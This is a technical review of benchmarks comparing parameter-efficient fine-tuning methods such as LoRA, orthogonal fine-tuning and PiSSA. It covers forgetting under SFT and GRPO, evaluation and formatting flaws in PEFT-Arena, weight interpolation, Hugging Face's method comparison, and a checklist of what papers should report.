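With SFT, every PEFT method reduced retention more on Llama than on Qwen. LoRA at rank 8 lowered Llama's mathematics score from 27.80% to 24.07% and its retention from 53.03% to 36.57%. Orthogonal fine-tuning with blocks of 32 raised the mathematics score to 30.60% but lowered retention by 12.3 points. IA³, which only rescales activations and trains fewer than a million weights, raised the mathematics score to 29.70% and lowered retention by 7.3 points. On medicine, VeRA beat orthogonal fine-tuning with blocks of 32 on both scores, though neither matched the starting model. The evidence for orthogonal fine-tuning therefore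 comes mainly from one model.

Huang and colleagues write that full fine-tuning brings the largest target gains and the most severe forgetting. In their SFT results, it did bring the largest gains for both models in both subjects, but it did not always cause the most forgetting. On Qwen mathematics, full fine-tuning lost 12.7 points of retention, while the larger version of MiSS, another relative of LoRA, lost 14.2 and PiSSA lost 22.2, so training fewer weights does not in itself protect a model's old abilities.

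### Reinforcement learning in the same comparison

Huang and colleagues also trained both models with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm from the previous section. Each cell gives the target score and then the retention score, in percent.

| Model and subject | Start | Full, SFT | Full, GRPO | LoRA, SFT | LoRA, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 35.3, 47.0 | 50.6, 34.2 | 47.6, 48.7 | 42.5, 39.2 | 46.9, 48.3 |
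| Qwen, medicine | 46.4, 47.0 | 53.6, 34.4 | 46.2, 43.2 | 47.9, 36.1 | 47.1, 42.8 |
| Llama, mathematics | 27.8, 53.0 | 33.9, 39.8 | 29.8, 52.2 | 24.1, 36.6 | 28.8, 52.2 |
| Llama, medicine | 41.4, 53.0 | 44.3, 26.0 | 45.9, 51.8 | 38.3, 28.0 | 45.0, 53.5 |

Retention was much better with GRPO than with SFT in every row. On Qwen medicine, however, the model learned almost nothing with GRPO, and its retention still fell by about 4 points. Switching from SFT to GRPO generally changed retention far more than switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

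SFT and GRPO also used very different training settings. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for GRPO, 50 times lower. The PEFT methods used a rate 20 times lower for GRPO than for SFT. Since Joshi and colleagues removed much of the forgetting in other SFT experiments by changing the learning rate and batch size, we can't tell from these results how much of the difference comes from GRPO itself.

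Longer reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems the model solved, a loss that single-answer accuracy doesn't show. Between steps 200 and 500 on Qwen mathematics, full fine-tuning raised single-answer accuracy from 47.6% to 48.9%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 78.6% to 73.6%. With orthogonal fine-tuning, that share fell by only 1.5 points.

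### Scores too low to be forgetting alone

Some of the retention losses in PEFT-Arena probably come from answers the grader couldn't parse. WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing should score about 50%. After SFT on mathematics, Llama scored 12.7% with full fine-tuning and 12.2% with LoRA at rank 8. These low scores are much more likely to come from a change in answer format than from lost knowledge of pronouns. With GRPO, the fully fine-tuned model scored 57.0%.

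The Qwen results on ARC, a set of school science questions, are just as odd. After training on mathematics with PiSSA, the model solved only 0.6% of HumanEval problems, yet its ARC score of 45.4% was the highest of the ten SFT models tested. The ARC scores can't be a simple measure of how much science each model remembered. Huang and colleagues present WinoGrande, ARC and four other tests as agreeing with their main retention score, but that agreement is weak evidence if the same formatting problem affects both the main score and the other tests.

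The length limit is another possible cause. The three main retention tests used a context length of 1,024 tokens, while the training responses could be up to 8,192 tokens. A model that has learned to write long solutions may run out of space before it reaches an answer. Huang and colleagues don't report how many responses this affected.

After full fine-tuning on mathematics, Qwen's score on Natural Questions fell from 26.4% to 2.1%, but its score on BIG-Bench Hard, whose questions require reasoning, fell only from 69.2% to 63.9%. If the limit were the main problem, its score on BIG-Bench Hard should have fallen more, so a new style of answering seems a likelier explanation for Qwen. Llama's score on BIG-Bench Hard did fall steeply, from 49.8% to 22.5%, and the limit could explain part of that.

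A different prompt or a longer limit might recover many of the lost points, which could change the ranking of methods. Rerunning the tests with an 8,192-token limit would show the effect of a longer limit without any new training.

### One learning rate and one run

Huang and colleagues used the same SFT learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, for all ten PEFT methods and report no search for better rates. The same rate can damage what a model already knows much more with some methods than with others. PiSSA trains the strongest components of each matrix, so it may need a lower rate than LoRA, which starts from an update of zero. PiSSA's retention score of 24.78% is therefore good evidence that it retains poorly at this rate, but weaker evidence that it does so in general.

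They also trained each model only once. The 19.6-point gap between PiSSA and orthogonal fine-tuning is probably too large to be chance, especially since PiSSA also did badly on medicine and on Llama. The 0.6-point gap between orthogonal fine-tuning and KeepLoRA could easily reverse in another run.

Four of the seven people behind PEFT-Arena (Zeju Qiu, Yandong Wen, Bernhard Schölkopf and Weiyang Liu) also helped develop orthogonal fine-tuning, and a fifth, Jiale Kang, helped develop MiSS. Their involvement makes a comparison by other researchers, with a separate learning-rate search for each method, more valuable. It doesn't make the results wrong, and the team has published its code and settings.

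### Models that go too far

The final model from SFT is often not the best one available. Huang and colleagues tested models partway between the starting and final weights. For LoRA and full fine-tuning, they multiplied the weight change by a number α between 0 and 1, as WiSE-FT did for CLIP.

Orthogonal fine-tuning needs a different calculation, because the average of two rotations is usually not a rotation. It builds each rotation R from a matrix Q:

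R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹

In two dimensions, Q contains a single number q, and R turns a vector by an angle of 2 × arctan(q). If q is 0.1, the angle is 11.4 degrees. Multiplying Q by √α gives a smaller rotation, so at α = 0.5 the angle is 8.1 degrees. These are the results for Qwen on mathematics:

| α | Target score | Retention score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 35.30% | 46.97% |
| 0.1 | 43.10% | 48.21% |
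| 0.3 | 45.77% | 48.64% |
| 0.5 | 46.63% | 46.93% |
| 0.7 | 47.40% | 45.28% |
| 0.9 | 45.00% | 44.32% |
| 1 (final model) | 46.93% | 44.37% |

At α = 0.5, the model keeps 97% of its target gain and recovers almost all of the retention it lost. Huang and colleagues call this pattern overshoot. Stopping training earlier would not have the same effect, because the retention score tends to fall before the target score rises.

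The dip in the target score at α = 0.9 suggests that differences of about 2 points can be noise. A developer should therefore choose α using separate validation questions. The method may also fail after large weight changes, as it did for some of the models Harmon and colleagues merged.

Overshoot also affects how methods compare. When Huang and colleagues scaled down LoRA's update layer by layer to match the layer that had changed least, its target score rose from 42.47% to 44.93% and its retention from 39.22% to 43.11%. LoRA had trailed the final model from orthogonal fine-tuning by 5.2 points on retention, and now trailed it by 1.3. Orthogonal fine-tuning also improved with the same adjustment and stayed ahead, but much of the original gap came from how far LoRA had moved the weights, which a developer can change after training.

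### Hugging Face's public comparison

Hugging Face's post *Beyond LoRA* (June 2026) begins by explaining why published comparisons with LoRA may be unreliable. The company's PEFT library contains more than 40 methods, and papers report that almost all of them beat LoRA. But researchers may spend less time tuning the competing methods than their own, and they choose the competitors and tests for each paper. LoRA is still by far the most popular method. Of 20,834 model descriptions on the company's site that name exactly one PEFT method, 98.4% name LoRA.

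Hugging Face's comparison uses the same starting model, data, code and hardware for every method. Its main task is the mathematics training described earlier, which starts from Llama-3.2-3B. This model has had no instruction training, so the target score partly measures whether it learns the expected answer format.

The online table, *PEFT method comparison*, includes the forgetting column described earlier, which is based on the loss on Wikipedia text. Readers can chart any two measures, and the chart highlights the methods on the trade-off curve. For example, they can plot forgetting against accuracy if they care about retention, or accuracy against memory if they have a small graphics card.

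The post itself compares methods by accuracy and memory:

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| BEFT | 32.9% | 20.2 GB |
| Ordinary LoRA | 48.1% | 22.5 GB |
| Rank-stabilized LoRA | 53.2% | 22.6 GB |
| Lily | 54.9% | 25.6 GB |

By these measures, rank-stabilized LoRA is on the trade-off curve. On a second task, teaching an image model to draw a particular toy cat, orthogonal fine-tuning scored higher than LoRA on similarity to the real toy (0.708 against 0.697) and used less memory (9.01 GB against 9.97 GB). These comparisons leave out forgetting, so a method that needs more memory than LoRA for the same accuracy would look like a poor choice in the post, even if it preserved far more of the model's old abilities.

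The two LoRA rows also show how much a setting can matter. Ordinary LoRA multiplies its update by α/r, where α is LoRA's scaling constant and r is the rank. The rank-stabilized version uses α/√r, which is eight times as large at rank 64. The two versions differ by 5.1 points in accuracy, three times the 1.7-point gap between rank-stabilized LoRA and Lily. With only 1,319 questions in GSM8K, the smaller gap could be due to chance.

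Hugging Face acknowledges that its settings may favor some methods and that a fair, exhaustive search across so many is difficult, so it lets anyone submit a better configuration. This can correct bad settings over time, but popular methods may get more tuning because they attract more submissions. If contributors tune only for accuracy, their methods will also look worse on forgetting than they need to. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* calls the comparison a rough overview and advises developers to measure retention themselves.

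### Columns, differences, charts and combined scores

The form in which a paper reports its results determines what readers can work out from them.

| Form | What readers can work out | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Two columns of scores, with a row for the starting model | Gains, losses, relative losses, distance from guessing, and a total with any weights | Results at other settings |
| Differences from the starting model only | Gains, losses and a total with any weights | How much of an ability is left, or whether the starting score was right |
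| A chart of target against retention | Which methods are on the trade-off curve | Exact scores, unless the data are available, and losses on single tests |
| One combined score | A ranking under the chosen weights | Either of the two results |

Combining the two results into one score discards the most information. On Qwen mathematics, full fine-tuning gained 15.33 points and lost 12.74, for a net gain of 2.59. KeepLoRA gained 5.23 and lost 3.22, for a net gain of 2.01. The net gains are close, but few developers would be as happy with one model as with the other.

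Differences in retention depend on a starting score that readers may not be able to check. An earlier workshop version of PEFT-Arena from 2026 reports that full fine-tuning on medicine lowered Llama's retention by 30.73 points, while the May version reports a loss of 27.00. The fine-tuned model scored 26.03% in both versions, but Huang and colleagues first gave the score of the model before fine-tuning as 56.76% for the medical comparison and later as 53.03%. Readers can find the cause of the discrepancy only because both versions print the scores as well as the differences.

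A chart is the best way to show several settings per method, as Biderman and colleagues did with different training lengths. Exact values are hard to read from a chart, so Hugging Face's page also lets readers export the data. A paper can print both results in a table next to the chart.

### The minimum a paper should report

Each of the following items would have prevented or exposed a problem in these comparisons.

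1. **The starting model's scores, measured with the same prompts and settings as the fine-tuned models.** The detailed results in PEFT-Arena list the untrained Llama model twice, with 49.75% and 59.28% on BIG-Bench Hard. That gap is larger than many of the losses the benchmark reports.

2. **Absolute scores for every test, before and after.** With GRPO and LoRA on medicine, Llama's retention rose from 53.03% to 53.53%, but the table in the May version prints the change as −0.86. The absolute scores reveal the mistake. Scores for single tests also show when one of them, such as Natural Questions, causes most of a loss.

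3. **The prompt, the length limit and the share of responses without a readable answer.** A two-option test with a score of 12% needs an explanation, and this share would probably supply it.

4. **The settings tried for each method and the rule for choosing among them.** Without these, readers can't tell whether PiSSA is a destructive method or just had too high a learning rate.

5. **More than one point per method.** Different lengths of training, learning rates or values of α would all do. The final models alone hid the fact that a smaller update would have improved LoRA on both scores.

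6. **Repeated training runs, or at least repeated tests of the same model.** PEFT-Arena gives the Qwen model trained with GRPO and LoRA on mathematics a retention score of 48.27% in one table and 44.64% in another. Compared with the starting score of 46.97%, one is a gain and the other a loss.

7. **Working code and full configurations.** Belanec and colleagues found that missing code and details often stop researchers from reproducing PEFT results. With the code, outsiders can rerun a comparison with the settings they think a method needs.

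Most of this takes little extra work because the researchers already have the scores, settings and responses, but repeating runs takes a lot of computing time. A typical LoRA run in PEFT-Arena took about 100 hours of GPU time for the 7B model, including the tests, so three runs of each of the six methods in the first table would take about 1,800 hours. A laboratory without that much computing time could repeat only the runs whose scores are close enough for chance to change the ranking.
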